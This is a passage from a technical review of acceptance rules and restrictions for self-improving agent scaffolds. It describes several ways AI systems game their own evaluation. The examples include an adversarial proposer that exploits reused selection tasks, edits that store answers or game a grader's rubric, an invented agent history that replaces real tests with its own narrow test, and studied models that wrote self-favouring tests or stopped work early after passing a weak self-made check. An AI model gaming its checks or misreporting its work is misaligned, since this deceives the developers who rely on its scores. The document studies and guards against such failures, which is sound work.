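In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the proposer could make one large improvement by deleting it. The usual rule kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false promotions and 10% to 33% lowered accuracy. PACE kept only the one real improvement in every run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 57 points under both rules. With the larger model, it rose by 74 points under PACE and 54 under the usual rule, but results under the usual rule varied so much across the five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

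The planted improvement was far larger than most edits can produce. With a milder handicap, the usual rule gained 18 points and PACE gained only 14.

The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the model's answers varied between attempts. The usual rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false promotions, while PACE kept fewer than one. The changes kept by the usual rule lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about five points but did no measurable harm to the largest. A plain paired test on all 40 problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring statistical evidence, whichever test was used. The main advantage of betting was that it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule.

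PACE's guarantee covers only single decisions, not the whole run, and it assumes a fixed candidate and fresh tasks. Most loops violate both assumptions, because they first pick the best of several candidates and they reuse the tasks in later rounds. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the guarantee no longer applies if a loop does either.

### Sharing the error budget among histories

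REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, limits the chance of even one false promotion in the whole run and covers all three sources of error. It returns only promotion decisions to the proposer, which makes the feedback histories countable, as in the work of Bertran and colleagues.

Suppose a loop tests eight candidates per round and has made two promotions before round 10. The promotions could have occurred in 36 pairs of rounds, and each could have gone to any of eight candidates, which makes 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories. A sign test is valid for each comparison that could follow from one of these histories, but there are many such comparisons.

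REUSE solves this by giving each comparison a small share of the total error limit α. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, the share is

δ = α / [ *t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1) ],

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds out of the previous *t* − 1. The first two factors divide the limit among rounds and among numbers of promotions. The other two divide it among the histories and the candidates. All the shares together add up to no more than α, however long the run lasts.

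Half of each share goes to the sign test, and the other half pays for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With α = 0.05, two cases show how the demands grow:

- In round 1 with one candidate, δ = 0.05 / (2 × 2) = 0.0125, so *p* must be at most 0.00625. Eight wins without a loss pass, since their probability is 1/256, or 0.0039. Seven do not.
- In round 10 after two promotions, with eight candidates, δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about two in a billion. The test now needs 30 wins without a loss.

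Much of the difference comes from testing eight candidates. If the developers use the evolve set to choose one candidate per round and test only that one, *K* is 1 and the second case requires 21 wins.

The table shows how many wins a candidate needs under each rule for a given number of losses. The PACE numbers apply only if the wealth did not reach 20 earlier.

| Rule | No losses | 2 losses | 4 losses |
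|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sign test at 5% | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| PACE | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| REUSE, round 1, one candidate | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| REUSE, round 10, two promotions, eight candidates | 30 | 38 | 44 |

Mender's candidate, with nine wins and four losses, passes only under the usual rule.

### The smallest improvement REUSE can detect

On a benchmark of 89 tasks, eight wins without a loss are a gain of 9 points, which a good early edit might achieve. Thirty wins are a gain of 34 points. If the incumbent already solves 60 tasks, a candidate can win at most 29, so no edit could meet a thirty-win requirement. Even the eight-win requirement is demanding in practice. If the two scaffolds disagree on 13% of tasks, or about 12, the candidate would have to win 11 of them to pass.

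For larger sets, Sun and colleagues derive an approximate minimum for the true gain that REUSE can reliably detect:

Δ = √( 2*d* ln(2/δ) / *n* ),

where *d* is the fraction of discordant tasks and *n* the number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks and *d* = 13%, the minimum is 1.1 points in the first case and 2.3 points in the second. The error share is six million times smaller in the second case, yet the required gain only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the share. With 10,000 tasks, a guarantee for the whole run is affordable. With 89, it would stop most loops after their first few promotions.

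A cleverer formula is unlikely to change this much. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the threshold must rise with each promotion about as fast as it does in REUSE. Their proof constructs a proposer that exploits the selection tasks using only keep-or-reject decisions, much like the leaderboard attack. Each of its candidates combines a tiny real improvement with a random quirk that has no effect on true performance. The proposer sizes the improvement so that a candidate passes only if its quirk happens to raise its score on the selection tasks, so every promotion reveals a lucky quirk. It then submits a final candidate that adds all the lucky quirks a second time and improves nothing, which passes if the threshold has risen too slowly. The construction uses graded scores, so it does not show whether the same holds for pass/fail benchmarks.

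Developers with a small benchmark can instead test fewer and larger changes. They might combine several edits that helped on the evolve set and test the bundle once. If the edits work together, the bundle has a larger effect than the individual edits, and testing it once uses less of the error budget than testing each edit separately. But a few worthless edits can get through along with the useful ones.

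### REUSE in a live search

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules in the same 200-round search in which the Bonferroni rule made no false promotions. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model proposed up to eight changes to a tabular-data classifier that predicts forest cover from terrain measurements. The researchers ran each rule 30 times and counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows the results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

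| Rule | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Final improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, best of up to eight candidates | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 |
| Usual rule, building on one of the four best versions so far | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 |
| Paired test at 5% for each candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 |
| Paired test with Bonferroni correction | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

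REUSE made no false promotions, but the usual rule produced an equally good final classifier. With 10,000 examples, the classifier improved by 7.19 points under both rules. The Bonferroni correction made the final improvement much smaller only on the smaller set. On the larger one, the final improvement was 6.90 points.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, because REUSE also screened its changes on 20,000 development examples. It tested only about four candidates per run on the evaluation set, whereas the other rules used that set in every round. When a variant of REUSE also tested a candidate every round, promotions per run fell from 3.2 to 1.0 with 2,000 examples and from 5.9 to 3.3 with 10,000, though there were still no false promotions. Much of REUSE's progress therefore depended on a large development set, which few agent developers have.

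Other differences may also keep the results from carrying over to scaffolds. The classifiers' settings could not store answers, as prompts can, and the classifiers gave the same output every time. Even the smaller evaluation set was more than 20 times the size of Terminal-Bench.

The lower bounds that REUSE keeps for auditors were valid in all 60 runs but conservative. With 2,000 examples, adding up the bounds for the separate promotions certified an average total gain of 0.9 points, when the true gain was 7.0. Comparing the final classifier directly with the original certified more, 3.1 points, because it subtracts one margin of error instead of one per promotion. The direct comparison is therefore more useful for judging the loop's total improvement.

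### Other acceptance rules

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, SGM, that also sets one error limit for the whole run. SGM replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test, and it confirms changes separately from the search that proposes them. It relies on a union bound, the principle behind the Bonferroni correction, so it too does not account for adaptive dependence on a reused set, as Sun and colleagues point out.

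In practice, SGM may rarely accept a change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* compared several rules on scaffolds with 20 editable components for reasoning, routing, memory and workflow. The tasks came from two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with 200 examples for validation and 300 for testing. Over 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one version of SGM accepted no changes and the other accepted three.

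The paper's own rule, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of harmful changes among those it keeps, which is more lenient than limiting the chance of keeping any harmful change. Each harmful change makes up a smaller proportion as more changes are kept, so TRUST can relax its tests over time. It uses a betting game like PACE's, and an LLM allocates more of the error budget to candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the LLM's assessments are poor.

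The experiments' settings made this guarantee quite weak. It allowed up to 30% of the kept changes, on average, to lower the true score by 10 points or more. It also held only if a candidate with a true loss of 10 points still appeared to lose at least 8 on reused examples, and the paper gives no way to check this from data. The measured results were much better than the guarantee, with only 2.8% of the changes that TRUST kept failing to improve the test score, compared with 45.6% under the usual rule.

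Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives auditors a certificate for each accepted edit that records how much of a fixed error budget the edit used. The test remains valid if it is stopped early. On 52 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the full system solved four more tasks than a control with one strong model and five more with another. Even if the control solved no task that the full system missed, four wins would happen by chance 6% of the time and five wins 3%. The experiment therefore shows that the method can run on real coding tasks but is weak evidence that it improves the agent.

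All these rules judge an edit by its overall effect, so an edit can pass even if it breaks tasks the agent used to solve. *SAGE* (2026) adds a safeguard against such regressions. It had a lower regression rate than the usual rule in 19 of 20 model-benchmark combinations, and the highest final score in all 20. One of its largest gains, from 34% to 49%, was on LiveMath, where a scaffold can score well by always choosing the tell-tale answer option.

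Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how much an edit must gain on previously failed tasks to outweigh possible losses on previously solved ones. Their rule requires the gain on failed tasks to add at least a set amount to the overall score, and results on solved tasks to change by no more than a set amount on average. Suppose Mender solves half its tasks, and an edit changes its success rate on those by at most 4 points on average. In the worst case, this lowers the overall score by 2 points, so the gain on failed tasks must add more than 2 points. Sampling error raises this requirement.

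Under the two conditions, the rule can't approve any improvement once an agent's success rate is high enough, because too few failures are left to fix. If the rule allows a 5-point change on solved tasks and the estimation errors total 10 points, that limit is about 86%. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, raises the limit. Their guarantee covers a whole run by adding up the error probabilities of its steps, but it requires fresh reference data after each adopted change.

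### What a false promotion costs

False promotions did little harm in the forest-cover search. Under the usual rule with 2,000 examples, each run had 2.5 false promotions on average, and the worst of the 75 false promotions lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Each run also had about ten real improvements, which more than made up for these losses. Sun and colleagues also ran REUSE without its final test, after weakening the screening so that more poor candidates got through. This led to six false promotions in ten runs but made no significant difference to the final classifiers.

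False promotions were more common on the scaffolds that TRUST edited, and they did more harm. The usual rule still achieved an average final gain of 23.6 points, compared with 24.8 for TRUST and 22.4 for PACE. TRUST's advantage over the usual rule is only slightly larger than its standard error. The gap was larger on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where the usual rule finished 4 points behind TRUST with one model and 7 points behind with the other. The usual rule's runs were also less steady. At some point in a typical run, the scaffold was about 5 points worse than an earlier version, which matters if the developers stop there.

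Hu and Tang tested whether stricter rules help over whole runs, using a plan fixed in advance. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving maths problems, with eight runs for each rule and setting. None of the three stricter rules reliably beat the usual one. A significance test at the 5% level lost most of the available gain on question classification and finished 7 points behind the usual rule with one model and 12 points behind with another. Some loops had only 16 selection tasks, so five wins without a loss amounted to a gain of 31 points, which few edits achieve.

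Hu and Tang suggest that the usual rule may become stricter when a loop reuses its tasks, because the next candidate has to beat a score that luck has inflated, without necessarily being as lucky. This would block some good edits as well as some harmful ones. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and they did not test agents or coding tasks.

However, the scores the loops reported were too high. With 16 selection tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out tasks, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. In these experiments, weak acceptance rules distorted developers' estimates of the agent's performance more than they harmed the performance itself.

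How strict a rule should be depends on the quality of the proposals. Hu and Tang derive the threshold that maximises the expected improvement from a single round. If proposals have an average true effect μ with standard deviation *s*, and the measured gain has standard error *e*, the loop should keep a candidate when its measured gain exceeds

−μ*e*² / *s*².

The formula assumes normal distributions and independent errors. If proposals neither help nor harm on average, the threshold is zero and the usual rule is the best choice. In most of the loops Hu and Tang studied, the first rewrite often helped but later ones were mostly harmful, so the threshold should be higher. Suppose Mender's edits lower the success rate by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error on 100 tasks is 3.6 points, so the threshold is 4.3. Mender's gain of 5 points would pass, although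 the sign test at 5% would require 7.

It is hard to know μ and *s*. Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs, but loops that used the resulting rule finished about 2 points behind loops that used the usual rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula also covers only one round, whereas each promotion changes what the proposer writes next.

False promotions cause some harm that final scores do not measure. Each worthless edit makes the scaffold longer and harder to maintain, and it may make every later task more expensive to run. It also misleads developers who use the list of accepted changes to learn which ideas work. No acceptance rule can protect anything that its tasks do not measure, such as a safety instruction whose removal leaves the success rate unchanged.

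For a loop like Mender's, with 100 selection tasks and a separate audit set, a threshold of 4 or 5 points is a reasonable compromise. Some worthless edits will get through, but the audit will test all the changes together before anyone relies on them. A loop that sends every promoted scaffold straight to users has no such check, so a guarantee for the whole run may be worth the thousands of tasks it requires.

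## Restraining what the search can fit

An acceptance rule is based only on an edit's results. If a line that fixes one known bug and a line that improves the agent's general behavior help it solve the same tasks, the rule gives the same decision for both. So developers can also limit what an edit may contain, how many changes it may combine and how much computation it may add.

### Two edits for the same bug

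Scaffolds are unusually easy to overfit because an edit can name a task, store its answer, add code that runs only when certain words appear, or raise the score by using more tokens. *RRSI* describes three resulting problems: the search fits patterns in the benchmark, keeps edits that scored well by chance, and accumulates complexity. Statistical tests address the second problem, and the other two call for limits on the edits.

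Suppose Mender fails to fix a date library that rejects the time-zone offset "+0530". The proposer could add either of these instructions to the prompt:

- **Time-zone edit:** "If a report mentions time zones, change parse_offset so that it also accepts offsets without a colon."
- **Rerun edit:** "If a report includes an input that triggers the bug, run it before and after your change. Do not finish until the result is different."

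The time-zone edit is almost certain to fix this bug, while the rerun edit only makes a fix more likely. The time-zone edit may even raise the score on the selection set, because the random split may have put other bugs from the same library there.

A reviewer can start by searching the evolve tasks for every name in an edit. The reviewer can reject the time-zone edit at this step because "parse_offset" occurs in only one project. The reviewer can then check whether the agent could apply the instruction to an unfamiliar project. *HarnessCompass* has its proposer check whether an edit would still help with an unfamiliar library, and discard the edit if it can't be rewritten to pass.

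The reviewer can also replay old transcripts to see when an edit would take effect. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this check for edits that give the agent advice at a particular moment. It uses pairs of runs, one successful and one failed, from tasks other than the one that inspired the edit. It rejects the edit if it would take effect in both runs of at least 90% of the pairs, or if it would single out successes more often than failures.

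Some edits encode the benchmark without naming anything in it. For example, a new time limit of 340 seconds looks like an ordinary setting even if it was chosen because Mender's slowest build takes 330 seconds. Ding and colleagues classify thresholds fitted to benchmark statistics as overfitting, along with rules that exploit how the benchmark's makers built its tasks. To catch such edits, the reviewer has to ask where each number came from.

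### How RRSI restrains the search

RRSI, developed by researchers at Google and three universities, lets the proposer change any part of the scaffold but restricts how the search moves from one version to the next. The proposer writes two candidates per round, and a run lasts 20 or 40 rounds.

The first restriction is a shrinking limit on the number of separate edits in one candidate. In round *t* of *T*, counting from zero, the limit is

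*b*(*t*) = *b*_min + (*b*_max − *b*_min) × ½(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)),

rounded to a whole number. In the coding experiment it fell from 4 to 1 over 20 rounds. Before rounding, the formula gives 4 edits in the first round, 2.5 halfway through and 1.02 in the last. Early candidates can combine changes that only work together, while later ones show more clearly which edit moved the score. The limit counts edits, not words, so a single edit could still contain a long list of answers.

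The loop also keeps a record of every candidate it has scored: the component changed, the idea behind the change, the code, the effects on score and cost, and whether the loop accepted it. The proposer reads this record to avoid wasting tests on ideas that have already failed. If the score has not risen by more than the noise over three rounds, one of the next two candidates must change a kind of component that no earlier candidate changed. The record does not reduce adaptive dependence, because it gives the proposer exact scores from the tasks that will be used to score its next candidate.

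Before the loop scores a candidate, an LLM critic reads the changed code and text. It rejects edits that contain task names, answers, task-specific values or other logic that only suits the benchmark, as well as additions that do nothing. The proposer may mention particular tasks when explaining an edit, as long as none of that content enters the scaffold. Screening comes first so that a leaking edit never gets an inflated score, which could lead later proposals to build on it.

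The fourth restriction is a noise band, δ, which the researchers measured by running the unchanged scaffold repeatedly. In the coding experiment, with two attempts at each of 89 tasks, δ was three passes out of 178, or 1.7 percentage points. A candidate must score no more than δ below the best so far, which stops the scaffold from getting worse through a series of small losses. In the coding experiment, a gain within the band doesn't count as an improvement, so a candidate with such a gain can be accepted only if it saves tokens or introduces a new kind of component.

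This band is narrow. If the agent varied between runs as much as the GPT-5.4 agents that Wang, Wang and colleagues tested on an earlier version of the same benchmark, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 3 points. A worthless edit would then exceed the band about a quarter of the time.

When a gain does exceed the band, the candidate must also satisfy a cost rule:

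Δ*C* ≤ β₀ + β₁Δ*S*,

where Δ*C* is the relative growth in tokens per attempt and Δ*S* is the gain in score as a fraction. In the coding experiment, β₀ was 0.10 and β₁ was 44.5, so each extra pass out of 178 allowed 25% more tokens on top of a basic 10%. One candidate in the first round won seven extra passes, which allowed growth of 10 + 7 × 25 = 185%. It used 130% more tokens and entered the scaffold. With four extra passes, the allowance would have been 110% and the rule would have rejected it. The rule is lenient enough to let one candidate more than double the agent's running cost, and the researchers had calibrated it on the opening rounds so that the largest real improvement there would pass.

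Finally, RRSI looks for components to remove, since instructions tend to pile up over long runs. If no candidate that changed a component has raised the score in the last four or five rounds, the loop lists that component for deletion and instructs the proposer to remove it. A single lucky score is enough to keep a useless component off the list.

*RRSI* draws an analogy between these limits and three standard ways of keeping a statistical model simple. L0 regularisation restricts how many coefficients are non-zero, like the limit on edits. L1 pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, like the removal of unproductive parts, and L2 shrinks coefficients without removing any, like the cost rule. Mathematical results about these methods don't carry over to a scaffold, because it has no fixed list of coefficients and the loop doesn't minimise any of these penalties.

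### Results on other benchmarks

The main comparison used Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work in which the agent reads a folder of documents and writes new ones for an LLM to grade. The researchers used 120 of its tasks for the search and held out 40 more. They then ran the final scaffolds on three other benchmarks of professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

The table compares RRSI with four earlier methods by their gains over the starting scaffold, in percentage points. All started from the same scaffold and used Claude Opus 4.8 with the same number of candidates. The earlier methods include Meta-Harness and AHE, which produced no average gain on 34 fresh Terminal-Bench tasks. Test-Time Harness Evolution (TTHE) maintains several scaffolds and has a model judge which to keep. *HarnessX* (2026) builds scaffolds from interchangeable modules and already includes a critic and an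 acceptance gate.

| Method | 120 evolve tasks | 40 held-out tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

RRSI had the smallest gain on the tasks used in its search and by far the largest on other benchmarks. Its confidence intervals for the three separate benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.8 points for the average. If the other averages are similarly uncertain, RRSI's 3-point lead over Meta-Harness is probably real, whereas the results for Meta-Harness, HarnessX and AHE are compatible with no change. A second RRSI search from the same starting point averaged 43.7, compared with 43.6 for the first. The paper reports only one search for each of the other methods.

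The final scaffolds help explain the difference. Meta-Harness had added a compulsory 730-word method that began by telling the agent that its document would be graded against a strict item-by-item rubric. TTHE had added about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. Neither named a task, so a search for task names would not have flagged either one. RRSI had accepted only four of 32 scored candidate edits. These four make the agent check its work before finishing, for example by looking for figures from the source documents that are missing from every file it wrote.

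RRSI also improved on its starting scaffold in two other fields. After a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 82.0% to 83.8%. After a search on engineering design tasks, the score on a separate engineering benchmark, Frontier-Eng, rose from 17.7 to 22.0. Simulators grade the engineering tasks, so this gain can't come from writing in a style that LLM judges score highly.

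### What the limits contributed

To see which restrictions mattered, the researchers switched them off in two groups. One group shapes proposals: the limit on edits, the record and the pressure to try new components. The other governs acceptance and includes the critic, the noise band and the cost rule. The table gives scores and average tokens per attempt.

| Search | Evolve tasks | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Other benchmarks | Tokens (millions) |
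|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Acceptance limits only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Proposal limits only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All restrictions | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Without restrictions, the search reached the highest score on the evolve tasks but gained only 0.6 points on other benchmarks, and it used well over twice the original number of tokens. Both groups of limits helped, and the acceptance limits saved the most tokens. RRSI's scaffold still uses 55% more tokens than the one it started from, so extra computation may explain part of its gain, but not its advantage over the unrestricted search, which used even more tokens.

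The experiment does not isolate the critic's effect, and the coding run gives little evidence that the critic was needed there. It rejected one of the 38 candidates it screened, because the proposer had named the wrong component, and none for benchmark-specific content. The proposer may not have written any benchmark-specific edits, or the critic may have missed some.

The researchers also tested a scaffold on a model not used in the search. They evolved the scaffold with Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising that model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 64.6% to 78.7%. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the same scaffold raised the rate from 11.2% to 14.6%, equivalent to three more of the 89 tasks. This suggests that the benefit of the edits isn't specific to one model. But the search had used the same 89 tasks, and a stored hint about a task could help either model, so the result provides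 little evidence about overfitting to the tasks.

### New tasks or new benchmarks

*RRSI* attributes the earlier methods' weak results to overfitting from repeated use of a finite evolve set, but the results on the held-out legal tasks don't clearly support so broad an explanation. All five methods gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points on those tasks, and the unrestricted search gained 2.0. Meta-Harness had the largest optimism gap, 1.3 points, and with only 40 held-out tasks even that could be due to chance.

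There was therefore little scaffold overfitting in the strict sense. The earlier methods had learned to do legal work for a particular kind of grader, and this skill carried over to new legal tasks but hardly at all to other professional work. Holdout erosion would not produce this pattern. A fresh sealed audit set from Harvey LAB would probably have confirmed all five gains.

For Mender's developers, the value of such restrictions depends on what they want to claim. This experiment gives no reason to expect a higher success rate from RRSI than from Meta-Harness if users bring new bugs from the same projects, but the restrictions may matter a great deal if users bring different kinds of work. In either case, RRSI repeatedly selects candidates by their scores on the same evolve tasks, so its final score on those tasks is not independent evidence.

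RRSI did less well in an outside test. Xia and colleagues ran several methods on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software problems, and tested the results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks from other code repositories. None of RRSI's candidates passed its own acceptance rule, so the researchers tested the one with the highest score on the evolve tasks. It gained 0.3 points on DeepSWE, or one more success in 339 attempts. Following RRSI strictly would have left the scaffold unchanged. That is still better than Meta-Harness's result, a gain of 2.0 points on the evolve tasks and a loss of 4.1 on DeepSWE.

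### Rules about content

*HarnessCompass* offers better evidence about new tasks from the same benchmark because it held out 450 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its rules ban task names, test names, private names from the code under repair, and code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. Advice must go in the prompt or memory, where the agent reads it as advice. Tools and control code must do something concrete, such as running a test and returning the error.

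The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time. The table compares the gains with those of AHE, which started from the same scaffold.

| Search | Rounds | Gain on 50 evolve tasks | Gain on 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 20 | +9.0 | +3.1 |
| Content rules | 2 | +8.0 | +6.8 |
| Content rules and agent feedback | 12 | +12.0 | +4.2 |
| Content rules, agent feedback and merging | 5 | +12.0 | +8.8 |

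With the content rules alone, most of the gain carried over to the held-out tasks. The researchers then asked the agent after each failure how the scaffold had hindered it, and gave its answers to the proposer. The gain on the evolve tasks rose but the held-out gain fell, with the rules still in force. The last step, which merges edits from two separate searches and drops doubtful or task-specific ones, restored the held-out gain. Content rules alone are evidently not enough once the proposer has richer feedback and more rounds. One possible weakness is that the rules are instructions in the proposer's prompt, so the proposer checks its own work.

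*HarnessEvolve* (2026) gives this job to a separate agent. For each changed file, the agent rates how much the edits embed failed questions and their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts the worked examples added. The loop rejects the update if either number is too high for any file. This check would catch copied answers but probably not Meta-Harness's advice about the rubric, which contains no failed questions, answers or worked examples.

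Xia and colleagues tested how much the wording of an edit matters. Their edits are instructions for the agent to recheck its decision against the current task when a particular situation arises. One edit originally instructed the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change, because a correct solution can leave unrelated failures unfixed.

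The full set of edits raised the success rate on DeepSWE from 73.2% to 76.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points, so it could be due to chance. When the researchers kept the same triggers but replaced the advice to recheck with a fixed correction, the rate fell to 65.5%, a drop that is much harder to attribute to chance. A fixed correction can work for the task it was based on and cause failures on others, even when it is applied at the right moment.

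### Keeping different solutions

A search that always builds on its highest-scoring scaffold can get stuck making small variations on one idea. To avoid this, *HarnessBank* keeps an archive sorted by the part of the scaffold an edit changes and the kind of failure it addresses. It keeps only the best scaffold in each category, and the proposer can combine edits from different categories. It does not sort by task, because keeping the best scaffold for each task would preserve solutions fitted to those tasks.

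*Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) runs several searches in parallel, each on its own changing subset of the development tasks, so that the branches develop different strengths. The branches may be useful together, but each has fewer tasks to learn from and can therefore overfit them more easily.

There is little evidence that diversity itself reduces overfitting. *HarnessBank* reports that the winning scaffolds on most benchmarks combined edits from more than one category, but it did not test the method without the archive. It did run the loop without its significance test. The final scaffold was just as good, but two scaffolds with no demonstrable benefit entered the archive, where later rounds could build on them. One contained new code that had never run. HarnessBank normally keeps such code out by requiring each addition to send a signal when it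 runs and rejecting any that doesn't, a check that any loop can add with little overhead.

### Costs and limits of restraint

Restrictions can also reject useful changes, and an unrestricted search does not always overfit. In a small experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, an optimiser rewrote a whole scaffold at once, with no validation or limit on tokens. The resulting scaffold solved 17 of 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks, while one from a restricted search that changed one module at a time solved 16. The unrestricted scaffold solved 10 of 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project and 7 of 20 from the project it had trained on. Its main drawback was that it used 452,000 tokens per task, compared with 47,000 for the restricted scaffold. When the researchers switched to a stronger model, the restricted scaffold solved 15 tasks and the unrestricted one 12.

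Limits on tokens are easy to enforce because a program can count them. Judging whether an edit is too specific is harder, and most of these systems leave that to a language model. Such a reviewer can miss bad edits, as Wahi's did. It may also share the proposer's blind spots, especially if both are the same model, as in RRSI.

Mender's developers can test a critic before they rely on it. They could write 20 edits that encode the benchmark and 20 that don't, mix them with real proposals, and count how many of each kind the critic rejects. The first 20 should include edits that don't name a task, like the 340-second time limit and the advice about the rubric, since a simple text search already finds the ones that do.

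## Checking for drift away from the task

A critic that reads each edit separately can miss self-referential drift, which develops over many rounds. The agent's edits and effort increasingly serve its own notes, tests, scores or procedures, and the meaning of the task influences them less. Each edit may look sensible, and none needs to mention a particular task.

### An invented edit history

Suppose Mender's developers try a second run in which the agent judges its own work. The proposer writes a checklist for a good repair, the agent uses it to grade its own attempts, and the loop keeps any edit that raises the average grade. At the start, Mender fixed 52 of the first hundred bugs. The hidden tests still run on those bugs, but nobody looks at the results until round 30.

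| Round | Edit the loop kept | Self-grade | Bugs fixed | Tokens spent on own tests, notes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a test that reproduces the bug before changing any code | 62% | 54 | 10% |
| 8 | Record the cause of each bug in a repair note | 75% | 56 | 16% |
| 15 | Finish once the agent's own test passes, because the project's tests are slow | 88% | 53 | 15% |
| 22 | Begin each attempt by reading the 20 best-graded repair notes | 94% | 50 | 31% |
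| 30 | Rewrite any repair note that lacks a required heading | 99% | 47 | 42% |

The first two edits help Mender fix bugs. The third replaces the project's tests with a narrower one that Mender wrote. After round 22, Mender uses notes from attempts that passed only this narrow test to guide every attempt. The last edit improves the notes but doesn't help Mender fix bugs.

This is not scaffold overfitting, because Mender now fixes fewer of the bugs used in the search and would probably do about as badly on new ones. The developers might find no optimism gap if they measured it with the hidden tests. It is not forgetting either, since Mender worked on the same kind of bug throughout. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, also lists forgetting and misleading self-written tests as separate failure modes.

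### Tests the agent writes itself

A test that an agent writes for its own work can mislead because the same misunderstanding may shape both the work and the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that had 12 hours to combine several views of a scene into one 3D reconstruction. The model created a measure that compared its result with only one view, scored well on it and stopped after 12.1 minutes. The measure could not detect surfaces visible only from other angles.

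In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models each write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could change both the program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers measured the program's real performance in games the model never saw. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random button presses.

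Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but lost it in later edits. In one Breakout run, a program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of its own tests throughout. The set-up explains part of the gap between test results and game scores. The hidden games behaved differently from the ones the models knew, for example by sometimes repeating the player's last action, so a program could pass a fair test of the ordinary game and still score badly.

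Allowing only changes that strengthened the self-written tests did not help much. Four of six models had lower final Breakout scores than with no restriction. Guo and colleagues therefore added an outside gate called SEAL, which compares the candidate with the current version on hidden games and returns only "accept" or "reject". With equal numbers of candidates, four models averaged 15.4 points with SEAL and 7.7 without any gate. They averaged 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a rejection, so most of the benefit in that comparison came from keeping the old version when a candidate failed, regardless of who wrote the test.

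*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studies self-written tests in office work. A model acts as an applied scientist who builds an agent for a business, for example to check invoices or answer an airline's customers. The model interviews a simulated client, builds the agent, writes its own benchmark and uses that benchmark to improve the agent. The researchers then score the agent on tasks the model has never seen.

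Of 132 builds, 86 reached a nearly perfect score on their own tests, 26 of them on the first attempt. The tests were small, with a median of 7.5 examples. They probably also left out much of what the client wanted, because the client revealed details only when asked, and a builder is unlikely to test for requirements it hasn't uncovered. Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 59% of the requirements on average.

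The researchers examined 13 of Claude Opus 4.8's 21 builds more closely, leaving out the eight whose first self-grade was already too high to improve. Over 24 improvement steps, self-grades rose by an average of 16.9 points per build and held-out scores by 3.2. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. But 6 of the 24 steps were false accepts, in which the self-grade rose and the held-out score stayed the same.

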